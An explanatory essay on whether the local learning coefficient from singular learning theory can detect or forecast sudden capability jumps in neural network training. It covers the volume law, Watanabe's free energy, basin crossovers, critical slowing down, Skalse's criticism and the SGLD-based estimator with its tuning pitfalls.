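# Can measures of model complexity detect or predict capability jumps during training?

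## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A neural network computes with a large number of adjustable values called parameters. At each step of training, an algorithm measures the network's error on some examples (the loss) and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a very large body of text. This average usually falls smoothly over a long training run, but particular abilities may improve less evenly. A model can be nearly useless at a task for most of the run and then become good at it within a short stretch. Some researchers propose detecting, and perhaps predicting, these capability jumps by tracking the model's complexity during training. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory (SLT),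 a branch of mathematical statistics.

The loss can fall smoothly while a model suddenly gains a new ability, because the loss is an average over thousands of different things the model might get right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, explains that a model may pick up skills one at a time, each quickly. Some skills matter for a great deal of text and others for very little, so they arrive at different times and the average loss still declines gently. Most individual jumps are too small to show in the average.

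Some reported jumps result more from how the test is scored than from how the model changes. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only when every token is right. A model that improves from 80 to 95 per cent accuracy on each token will go from about 11 to about 60 per cent on the test, so a steady gain will look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that supposedly emergent abilities are artefacts of this kind of scoring. Barez and colleagues accept the argument for only some cases, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in the model's internal representations.

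During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at one moment, and run evaluations on some of them. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) describes leading developers' safety frameworks as running evaluations at intervals and reacting to the results. This approach suits quantities that change gradually. If a model gains an ability the day after a test, it keeps training with that ability until the next test, which will not detect it either if nobody has written an evaluation for it. Barez and colleagues argue that testing intermediate checkpoints gives only limited assurance about the finished model, because a little more training may be enough to produce something new.

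### Two standard examples

The best-known jump in language models involves induction heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, that carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Marsh" followed "Eleanor" once, the head makes "Marsh" more likely when "Eleanor" appears again. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies some information about each token into the next position. The induction head can then find positions where the previous token was "Eleanor" and copy the tokens at those positions.

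Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form abruptly and early in every model with more than one layer. To see what the heads do, they compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. A bigger gap means that the model benefits more from the additional text it has read. Most of the gap opened in the same narrow window in which the heads formed, while the overall training loss showed only a small bump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, the timing of the improvement shifted with that of the heads. They also inferred that dangerous behaviour might form just as abruptly.

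In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer of about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetical operations. In their most striking run, the operation was division modulo 97 and the network was trained on half of the table. It learned that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of learning the other half until about step 100,000 and came close to full accuracy there only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues used the name grokking for this sudden generalisation long after a network has fitted its training data. Training accuracy was almost flat after the first 1,000 steps, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the later improvement.

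Power and colleagues ended their paper with a plan to test whether the flatness of the region where a network settles correlates with how well it generalises. The LLC comes from the same idea but uses a more careful definition of flatness.

### Degeneracy and the volume law

For a network with only two parameters, each pair of values is a point on a map, and the loss at that point is the height of the ground. This surface is called the loss landscape. A real network's landscape is defined the same way but has millions or billions of directions instead of two. Training moves the network downhill. A basin is the region around a local minimum, a point from which no small step leads lower.

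In a real landscape, the bottom of a basin is rarely a single point. Some parameters can usually change, sometimes by a lot, without changing the loss, and the extent of this freedom near a point is its degeneracy. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives the example of a dead neuron, a unit that outputs zero whatever its input. The parameters that multiply its output can take any value because the result is always zero. Other freedoms are built into the architecture and are present everywhere, so we learn little from them. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, stresses in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode *31*) that different regions of the landscape have different kinds and amounts of degeneracy, and that these reflect different ways of solving the problem.

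Many central theorems of classical statistics require that different parameters always give different models, which is false for neural networks. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT) for models that don't meet this requirement. It is a theory of Bayesian learning, in which the learner assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters and updates it as data arrive. The theory measures the complexity of a whole model with one number, the learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted this number to the neighbourhood of one particular solution.

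The definition goes by volume. Take a local minimum of the loss, where "loss" means the average over everything the data source could produce and not just over one training set. Draw a small ball around the point. Choose a tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of those parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and it does so according to the law

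V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, λ is the LLC, and the whole number m is the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and λ alone sets the rate. The LLC therefore measures how fast the volume of nearly-as-good parameters shrinks as the tolerance is reduced. A low LLC means that much of this volume remains, so the solution is more degenerate and simpler.

For example, if the loss is w², it stays within ε of its minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The second curve is much flatter near its minimum, so its interval is longer when ε is small. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Each squared term therefore adds 1/2 to λ. Murfet gives a rule of thumb based on this. If a network has ten parameters but its loss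 near the minimum looks like a sum of only eight squares, the LLC is 8/2 = 4, whereas ten squares would give 5.

The rule stops working when directions interact. Levine (2026) introduces the subject to mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety* with the loss (w₁w₂)². This loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so its lowest points form a cross. Either parameter can vary freely while the other is zero, but the loss rises when both move away from zero. Within the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the low-loss region has area 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The exponent of ε gives λ = 1/2, and the single factor of log 1/ε gives m = 2. The table adds another loss, which Lau and colleagues use as an illustration, and compares how fast each region shrinks.

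| Loss near the minimum | Low-loss volume V(ε) | Shrinkage of V as ε goes from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 100-fold | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 10-fold | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 10,000-fold | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 4ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | about 55-fold | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | about 10-fold | 1/4 | 1 |

The LLC measures complexity in the sense of how much information it takes to specify where in the ball the good parameters are. A smaller region takes more bits to specify, and each halving of an already small tolerance adds about λ bits. In 1997, before the LLC was introduced, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried measuring a network by the precision its parameters require, though Lau and colleagues point out that a correct version has to allow for degeneracy.

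Counting parameters, the obvious alternative, can't detect changes during training, because the count is the same at every point in the landscape and at every training step. It does give the right answer for a basin shaped like an ordinary bowl, where λ is half the number of parameters. But basins with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in size. Both losses in the table have two parameters, yet at ε = 10⁻⁴ the region with loss below ε is about 700 times as large for the cross as for the bowl.

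Curvature, the other candidate, does vary from place to place. It measures how sharply the loss bends upward from the minimum, and for an ordinary bowl it affects only the constant c. At every tolerance, the region for the loss 100w² is a tenth as large as the region for w², but both shrink at the same rate. Curvature is zero in degenerate directions, so it can't be used to distinguish them. At the origin, (w₁w₂)² and w₁²w₂⁴ both have zero curvature in every direction, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. Curvature also depends on the units used for the parameters, whereas Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC is unchanged by any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

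Nobody can calculate the local learning coefficient (LLC) exactly for a large transformer, and a network in mid-training is seldom at an exact minimum. Researchers instead plot an estimate, which they obtain by sampling parameters around a checkpoint.

### From a measure of complexity to a monitor

The link between geometry and capabilities rests on a conjecture that when a network learns something new, more of its parameters start to matter. If training brings the dead neuron from the earlier example into use, its parameters can no longer vary freely, and the LLC should rise. A new internal mechanism such as an induction head constrains many parameters at once. If it forms quickly, the LLC might change quickly too, even where the loss barely changes.

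Lau and colleagues propose the idea in the outlook of their paper, where they call detecting phase transitions and emergent abilities an exciting direction for research. In this literature, a phase transition is a rapid move from one kind of solution to another. In July 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden set out a fuller programme, developmental interpretability, in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They proposed to understand a network by following the key steps in its growth, as embryologists do with animals. Their more modest hope was to learn when a network's structure changes and which parameters are involved, so that evaluators would know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could prevent a dangerous capability from forming, or abort the run. Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, describes the aim as tools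 for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities".

That October *Announcing Timaeus* introduced a research organisation devoted to the programme. The announcement credits the programme to Murfet, as Hoogland does in AXRP's episode *38.2* (2024). *Timaeus in 2024* describes a broader agenda about how training data give rise to a model's behaviour, in which detecting transitions is no longer the only aim.

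Hoogland motivates the work with the history of the steam engine. By the early nineteenth century, engineers had improved the engine through decades of tinkering, without a theory of heat. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended wrought iron in place of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. Thermodynamics came later, along with theories of critical phenomena that explained when mechanical systems suddenly fail and how one might predict it. Hoogland likens tests for dangerous capabilities to the pressure tests, and hopes that SLT will become the equivalent of the later theories. The comparison is a good argument for having a theory, although in Hoogland's account the valves and pressure tests came first. It does not show that the LLC is the right quantity to measure.

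The LLC is attractive as a gauge because it can be computed without deciding beforehand which capability to look for. Other sensitive measures lack this advantage. Olsson and colleagues could pinpoint when in-context learning arrived because they had built a score specifically for it. Progress measures, which track a mechanism while it forms, typically require someone to have taken the finished mechanism apart first. Neither approach is available to a developer worried about an ability that nobody has thought of. Barez and colleagues report one case in which the LLC's generality helped. Researchers tracked a version of the LLC for each attention head in a toy transformer and found a circuit that nobody had described before.

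The drawback of this generality is that a jump in a single number shows the developer that something has changed, but not what. The change might be a new ability, a simpler implementation of an old one, or something that doesn't matter for behaviour, so someone still has to investigate.

The programme's founders listed ways it might fail, including two that would make a monitor useless. Transitions might be too rare, with most important structure forming gradually and leaving no mark, or so frequent that a monitor would raise constant alarms and nobody could pick out the important ones. *Announcing Timaeus* calls the uncertainty about how common transitions are the strongest criticism its founders knew of. A jump in what a model can do also does not guarantee a jump anywhere in its parameters. Barez and colleagues describe later experiments on induction heads, in controlled settings, where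 many heads each develop gradually and their combined effect produces the sharp change in behaviour. Murfet said in the AXRP interview that it remained unclear whether phases and phase transitions are relevant to very large models. Two years later, Levine still describes the tracking of LLC jumps as work on relatively small networks with preliminary validation.

### Marking, detecting and predicting

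Researchers in this field use "detect" to mean different things. Lau and colleagues write that Hoogland and others have shown how LLC estimates can detect the transitions by which small language models acquire in-context learning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes the same work as detecting stages retrospectively. Both descriptions are fair, but a safety team will naturally take "detect" to mean detection during a training run. It helps to distinguish between using the LLC to identify jumps in hindsight, to detect them as they happen, and to predict them.

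To mark jumps in hindsight, a researcher takes a finished run with all its checkpoints and asks whether the LLC curve turns when abilities appeared. The researcher must date each jump without using the LLC. For example, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) counts a capability as acquired when accuracy first passes 50 per cent and stays above it for three checkpoints in a row. The researcher must also count the misses, both turns without a jump and jumps without a turn. A curve with enough turns will match any list of events, especially if the researcher picks the smoothing after seeing the list. Repeating the run with other seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, guards against this, because the turn and the jump should shift together in time if the connection is real.

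Live detection is hard because the monitor has only the checkpoints up to the present. A plateau is easy to recognise once the curve has left it, but while it is happening, the last few points may just be noise. Evidence for live detection would therefore have to come from a rule fixed before the run began, together with a record of how long after each jump the alarm sounded. It should also include the false-alarm rate, the share of runs without the jump in which the monitor alarms. Measuring that rate requires blocked runs, training runs built so that the capability cannot form, because in an ordinary run one can always claim after a premature alarm that the jump is still coming. If a benchmark that takes little compute would have given the alarm at the same checkpoint, the LLC has added nothing. The exception is abilities for which no benchmark exists, and demonstrating that benefit requires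 finding such an ability.

A detector that is somewhat late could still be useful. Barez and colleagues sketch a routine in which developers set an acceptable range for some measured quantity in advance. If the quantity leaves that range, the developers change the data or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that carries out the whole routine at scale.

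To predict a jump, a measure must give a warning before it happens. The lead time is the number of training steps between the warning and the jump, so a change in the LLC that coincides with the jump has a lead time of zero, however clearly it marks the event. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* says it is unsettled which comes first, the change in the LLC or the jump, and Barez and colleagues judge that nobody has yet shown the LLC anticipating a transition. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* says that an earlier proposal for a different kind of warning signal lacks a lead time, calibration, a false-alarm rate and a comparison with simpler methods. A forecast is calibrated if its stated uncertainty is right, so that jumps fall within its 90 per cent intervals about 90 per cent of the time. The paper also reports an indicator that needed no labels but failed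 a confirmatory test.

The simpler methods can work surprisingly well. Aoyama and Wilcox, whose work the same paper discusses, predict when induction heads will form from the batch size, the length of the texts and the statistics of word pairs, which a developer knows before training starts. Their formula gives the same predicted time for every run with the same settings. To improve on it, a forecaster who watches the LLC would have to tell which of two runs with the same settings will jump first.

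## What the theory predicts about jumps

SLT predicts that as a Bayesian learner receives more data, it will move abruptly from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, at amounts of data that one can calculate. Networks trained by gradient descent also jump, but it is much less clear that they do so for the same reason or on the same schedule.

### From the volume law to the free energy

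A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings, called the prior. After n examples, the weight of a setting is its prior probability multiplied by exp(−n × its average loss on those examples). Normalizing these weights gives the posterior. To compare two basins, we add up the weights inside each. A basin's free energy F is minus the natural logarithm of this total, so the basin with the lower free energy has more posterior probability. If their free energies differ by 1, it is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

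The volume law turns this sum into a short formula. Let L be the loss at the bottom of a basin. Every setting in the basin shares the factor exp(−nL), and what remains is exp(−n × excess loss), where the excess is measured from the bottom. A setting whose excess is much larger than 1/n contributes almost nothing, while one well below 1/n contributes nearly its full prior weight. The remaining sum is therefore roughly the volume V(ε) at the tolerance ε = 1/n, which is c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of the whole product is

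F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

This is Watanabe's free energy formula. His proof uses algebraic geometry and assumes, among other things, that the loss is analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The constant includes the prior probability around the solution.

The first term measures inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data, n, while the second measures complexity and grows only with log n. Levine derives the complexity term for a minimum shaped like an ordinary bowl with d parameters. The posterior concentrates in a ball whose radius shrinks like 1/√n, so its volume shrinks like n^(−d/2) and each parameter adds ½ log n to the term. Degenerate directions add less because the data do not have to fix a value for them.

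### A crossover between two basins

Suppose basin A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while basin B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50. B is slightly more accurate and much more complex. If we ignore the lower-order terms, the free energies are as follows.

| Examples n | A: 0.50n + 10 log n | B: 0.49n + 50 log n | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569.1 | 835.4 | A |
| 10,000 | 5,092.1 | 5,360.5 | A |
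| 42,600 | 21,406.6 | 21,407.0 | almost equal |
| 100,000 | 50,115.1 | 49,575.6 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 40 log n, which gives n/log n = 4,000 and n ≈ 42,600. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that, when the constants are equal, the crossover occurs where n/log n equals the rise in LLC divided by the fall in loss.

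The posterior switches quickly from A to B, though neither basin changes. Near the crossover, each further example changes the difference in free energy by about 0.009. If these are the only two basins, the posterior goes from 99 per cent in A to 99 per cent in B within about 1,000 examples, or 2.4 per cent of the data so far.

If there is also a basin C with loss 0.48 and an LLC of 60, C overtakes A at about 25,400 examples, long before B would have, and the posterior never settles in B. Chen and colleagues derive the general rule that if the posterior passes through a series of basins, each move must raise the LLC by more per unit of loss reduction than the move before it. Going from A to B raises it by 4,000 per unit and going from B to C by only 1,000, so the posterior skips B.

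The LLC does not have to rise at a jump. If two basins fit the data equally well, the terms in n cancel, and the basin with the lower LLC has an advantage that grows with log n. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) applies this to grokking, where a memorising and a generalising solution can both have almost no training loss. The LLC also fell during some stages of training in the small transformers studied in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024). That paper notes that a fall in LLC at constant loss would lower the free energy, but describes a full theoretical account of these stages as an open problem.

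These predictions rely on a formula that becomes exact only as n goes to infinity. When n is small, the constants matter. In the toy network that Chen and colleagues studied, including them moves one predicted crossover from about 327 examples to about 380. The approximation is a more serious concern for large networks. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an online essay, accepts the theorem but argues that with finite data the error could be enormous, perhaps exponential in something like the number of parameters. Chen and colleagues treat the formula's accuracy at finite n as a question for experiment, and it did well in their toy network.

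### Why the crossover is not a forecast of training

In the formula, n is the number of examples, which may stay fixed during training. Power and colleagues' network trained on the same half of a division table throughout, so n was the same when it memorised those entries as when it finally generalised to the rest. Replacing n with the number of training steps is unjustified in such a case, and Cullen and colleagues explicitly decline to do it. They use SLT to determine which basin the posterior favours, and treat the timing of the move as a question about training dynamics.

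Language models usually see new text at every step, so for them n does increase during the run. But the posterior can shift its weight from A to B regardless of what lies between them, while gradient descent has to move through the landscape in small steps. Chen and colleagues therefore write that Bayesian and training-time transitions need not be related. If two regions are far apart, or a high barrier lies between them, the Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training. In the posterior of their toy network, they found a transition that they never saw in a training run.

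A weaker proposed link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, is that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, a Bayesian transition exists between the same two solutions. Even if this hypothesis is true, some Bayesian transitions will never lead to a jump in training, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every transition would sometimes raise a false alarm. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the link between the theory and ordinary training conjectural.

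There is a good argument that the two processes resemble each other. Adding random noise of the right size to each gradient step gives stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). If the steps are small, the parameters in the long run visit each region about in proportion to its posterior probability. Ordinary training is also noisy, because it computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Cullen and colleagues cite Mandt and others (2017) for the claim that such training often approximates sampling from a tempered posterior, which gives the data more or less weight than Bayes' rule would. Levine adds that Khan and Rue derive gradient descent and many other training algorithms as approximations to a single Bayesian rule.

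The resemblance holds best in the long run, but predicting a jump requires knowing when it will happen. If noise has to carry the network over a barrier, the expected wait grows roughly exponentially with the height of the barrier relative to the noise. This is the same relationship as Arrhenius's law for chemical reactions, which researchers have also tested on toy networks. Until the network crosses the barrier, the long-run distribution is a poor guide to where it is. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), for example, presents a Bayesian theory of how a copying mechanism forms in transformers. Its predictions agree with ordinary training partly because the researchers filtered out runs that had got stuck in poor local minima. This is reasonable when testing where training ends up, but the stuck runs are essential for monitoring, because in them the jump comes late or never. Noise from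 small batches also differs from the uniform noise of SGLD, because its size depends on the direction and on the position in the loss landscape.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how SGLD moves along a set of equally good solutions once the loss has reached its minimum. SGLD drifts from less degenerate regions towards more degenerate ones, which fits the idea that the LLC should fall when a network finds a simpler solution at the same loss. However, this drift becomes extremely strong close to the more degenerate region, so the clearest sign of the move would come when it was nearly over.

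### The "opposing staircases" problem

In September 2026 Levine posed the connection between the Bayesian theory and gradient descent as an open problem for mathematicians, called "Opposing staircases". Chen and colleagues had used the phrase to describe training runs in which the estimated LLC stepped up each time the loss stepped down. Levine asks for a proof or refutation in a much simpler setting, the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn.

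Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training of such networks exactly for suitable starting weights. The network learns the components of the data one at a time, strongest first. If a is the amount it has learned of a component with strength s, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the unit of time. When a is tiny it grows exponentially, but for a long time the growth is too small to affect the loss. Then a rises to s in a short interval and levels off. With several components, the loss descends a staircase.

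Each plateau of this staircase lies near a saddle, a point where the landscape is level but from which it slopes down in some directions. The definition of the LLC fails there because it requires the low-loss volume V(ε) to vanish as ε shrinks, and near a saddle V(ε) always includes the parameters whose loss is lower than the saddle's. Levine suggests counting only the parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and asks whether the resulting exponent rises as the loss falls. Researchers can still run the usual estimator at a saddle, which Levine recommends as a first check, but the theory has not yet defined the quantity they would be estimating.

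### Skalse's criticism and the replies

The researcher Joar Skalse objected to SLT on different grounds in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n. Skalse argues that this result does not explain why neural networks generalise, although some posts on the forum gave the impression that it does. How a learner generalises depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the parameters. In Skalse's view, SLT abstracts away from both, so it cannot show whether the functions with low LLCs are simple in the ordinary sense.

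Skalse describes a 15-parameter model that computes polynomials of degree four. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, that of x³ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, a product of five. Given the data point (1, 1), the most natural guess is f(x) = 1. Skalse claims that f(x) = x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient λ, because setting the long products to zero leaves many parameters free. But a squared product contributes 1/2 to λ however many factors it has, so each function has λ = 5/2 at its most degenerate point when it is the true one. The function x⁴ is favoured only by its higher multiplicity m (11 against 7). The example does work if the coefficients are instead powers of single parameters (a square for x³, a cube for x², up to a fifth power for the constant), since λ is then about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant function. Skalse is therefore right that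 a model can be built in which the less plausible function has the lower LLC.

Murfet replied that he thinks SLT comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, but conceded that existing results are far from answering the separate question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse responded that this was exactly the criticism. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam defended the theory by arguing that the learning coefficient does take the prior and the parameter-function map into account, since changing either can change its value. Another reply called the polynomial example pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere, whereas a neural network has some that exist only in parts of the landscape. Skalse agreed that the example was artificial and that a low LLC almost certainly does go with simplicity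 in neural networks, but maintained that this link is an additional assumption and not a consequence of the theorems.

The two sides disagreed less about jumps. Skalse wrote that SLT might well give a good account of grokking, and Murfet's side said the theory's present value lies in understanding phase transitions. Skalse also did not object to treating gradient descent as Bayesian sampling, because the two are similar in experiments. One defender of SLT thought they probably differ more than Skalse suggested, and said that SLT is "not yet a theory of deep learning". Another commenter argued that explaining why networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise requires distinguishing the two processes. Skalse answered that the memorising solution has some posterior probability, so training should occasionally find it, and asked whether the observed frequency is far from the predicted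 one.

Skalse's other objection is more directly relevant to a monitor. The theorem that the most degenerate points eventually dominate the posterior requires both unlimited data and an analytic loss. The loss min(|x|, |y|) is not analytic because it has sharp creases. Its most degenerate point is the origin, but a random walk on it spends most of its time elsewhere. Many networks have similar creases in their loss because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Skalse accepts that smooth networks can approximate these networks, but doubts that the approximation is safe when combined with the limit of infinite data.

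### When a jump should give warning

Even if a network's jumps followed the free energy formula exactly, tracking its LLC would give no warning of them. In the example, A's LLC is 10 at 1,000 examples and still 10 at 42,000, shortly before the jump to B at 42,600. Predicting that jump requires the loss and LLC of B, which the network has not yet reached. If C is added, the network jumps to C instead, at 25,400 examples, although nothing about A has changed.

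Measurement in practice has the same limitation. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes how researchers apply SLT during training by treating the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a separate small Bayesian model. They use a prior proportional to exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²), which keeps the sampled parameters w close to the checkpoint w₀. A larger γ keeps them closer. This prior lets researchers describe one neighbourhood at a time, but it also makes the sampler less likely to reach the next basin.

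In dynamical systems theory, whether the present basin shows signs that the network is about to leave it depends on the kind of transition. For example, the loss x⁴/4 + rx²/2 has its minimum at zero while r is positive. Once r is negative, zero is no longer a minimum, and two new minima move away from it continuously. Before that happens, the system recovers from a small push in a time proportional to 1/r, so as r falls slowly from 0.5 to 0.01, the recovery time grows from 2 units to 100. This slower recovery is called critical slowing down, and ecologists and climate scientists look for it as a warning of tipping points. Random disturbances also carry the system further as r approaches zero, because the landscape is flattening.

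In this example, the LLC is exactly 1/2 for every positive r and falls to 1/4 only when r reaches zero, so its true value would give no advance notice. An estimate might, because sampling explores the landscape at a finite tolerance, and once r² is small compared with that tolerance, the bottom of the basin already looks like x⁴. Hoogland and colleagues, who take part of their motivation from this branch of mathematics, note that bifurcation theory concentrates on degeneracy at the boundaries between stages, whereas they study how degeneracy changes over a stage.

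In a jump between two stable basins, by contrast, the system sits at the bottom of A until noise carries it over the barrier into B. The bottom of A need not flatten beforehand, so recovery from a small push can be as fast just before the jump as at the start. If conditions stay constant, the chance of a jump in the next thousand steps doesn't depend on how long the system has already waited. A forecaster could learn the average rate from many runs, but measurements at the bottom of A would not show which run will jump first. The crossover in the free energy formula is a competition between two basins of this kind. Cullen and colleagues call it a first-order transition, the physicist's term for an abrupt switch between separate states.

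Some abrupt jumps can be detected in advance because the basin holding the system flattens before it disappears. For example, the loss x³/3 − μx has a minimum with curvature 2√μ and a barrier of height (4/3)μ^(3/2). As μ falls from 1 to 0.01, the curvature drops from 2 to 0.2 and the barrier from about 1.3 to 0.0013. The system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as the minimum nears its vanishing point at μ = 0, although noise will usually push it out somewhat before then.

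In both cases with a warning, an external parameter, r or μ, slowly changes the landscape. In ordinary training on fixed data, the loss landscape stays the same and only the network moves. Something similar could still happen if the network drifted along a valley floor into a flatter stretch, or if a developer changed the data mixture partway through. Whether real capability jumps happen in either of these ways is an empirical question that the free energy formula does not settle.

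In the deep linear network, a component with s = 1 and τ = 0.5 is half learned after about 1.7 units of time if a starts at 0.001, and after about 3.5 units if a starts at 0.000001. Both runs stay near the same saddle at first, with almost the same loss and local geometry, so a measure of that geometry can hardly distinguish them. Someone could predict the jump by extrapolating a, which grows exponentially from the beginning, but they would need to know in advance which component the network is going to learn.

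## Estimating the learning coefficient and checking the estimate

To estimate the LLC, researchers let a network's parameters wander near a checkpoint and record how much the loss rises. In a very degenerate basin the average rise is small. Lau and colleagues turned this idea into an estimator that runs on large networks:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at the checkpoint).

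Here n is the number of training examples and β is a setting called the inverse temperature. If w₀ is the checkpoint, the sampled parameters w follow a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²).

The second term is the prior that ties the samples to the checkpoint, and γ is called the localisation strength.

The factor nβ follows from the volume law. If we ignore γ and assume that the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ, the excess loss of a random sample has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). Its mean is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. The mean excess loss is 1/(2nβ) for the loss w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4, which match the exact values.

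Every β gives the same estimate in these two examples, but in general the volume law holds only at small tolerances, so nβ has to be large. Lau and colleagues use Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n, which makes the average loss agree with the free energy in its leading terms. The estimate can still converge slowly as nβ grows. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the estimate a perfect sampler would give for the loss u²v², whose LLC is 1/2. It is about 0.43 when nβ is 10,000, mostly because of the logarithm in the volume law.

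### The sampling procedure

The sampler is SGLD, the noisy version of gradient descent. It starts at the checkpoint and repeats the step

w ← w − (η/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + √η ξ,

where η is the step size, L_B is the loss on a small random batch of data, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise for every parameter. The gradient pulls the parameters towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them around.

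At each step the program records the batch loss, which it already computes for the gradient. The first records are too low because the sampler has only just left the checkpoint, so researchers discard these early records, called the burn-in, and average the rest. Lau and colleagues kept only the last tenth of each run of the sampler (a chain) for their deep linear networks and image classifiers. The program then subtracts the loss at the checkpoint from the average and multiplies the difference by nβ. Researchers often run several chains and average their estimates. The differences between chains also show how much the estimate varies by chance.

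### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler does not get far enough from the checkpoint in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical error inflates the estimate or makes the sampler diverge. The step size affects the estimate even when the sampler is stable. For the loss u², whose LLC is 1/2, Cai measured an average of 0.528 with one step size and 0.555 with twice that step size, close to what the theory of the discrete sampler predicts.

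To calibrate the step size, Lau and colleagues use a diagnostic from a related algorithm that accepts or rejects each proposed step to cancel the numerical error. SGLD skips this test, but a researcher can still compute the acceptance probability on, say, one step in twenty. They recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower value means that the steps are too long and should be shortened. The appendix that gives this advice mixes up when to shorten the steps and when to lengthen them.

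The chain must also be long enough. The recommended check is to plot the loss and wait until it is flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. For a bowl-shaped direction with curvature a, where the loss is aw²/2, the update rule implies that the spread of the samples approaches its final value over about 1/(η(nβa + γ)) steps. In their grokking study, Cullen and colleagues used a step size of 0.0001, with nβ = 30 and γ = 5. With these settings, the spread settles over about 290 steps in a direction with curvature 1, but over about 1,250 steps in one with curvature 0.1. Their chains had 700 steps, so the samples were probably still spreading along the flatter directions when sampling stopped.

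The localisation strength involves a trade-off. With a small γ, the sampler may wander into a region with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. With a large γ, the pull back to the checkpoint overwhelms the gradient and the samples no longer reflect the landscape. The bowl shows how this happens. Each direction should contribute 1/2 to the estimate, but with localisation it contributes

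½ × nβa/(nβa + γ).

A direction with curvature γ/(nβ) contributes half as much to the estimate as it should, and flatter directions contribute even less. The estimator therefore treats weakly curved directions as if they were degenerate.

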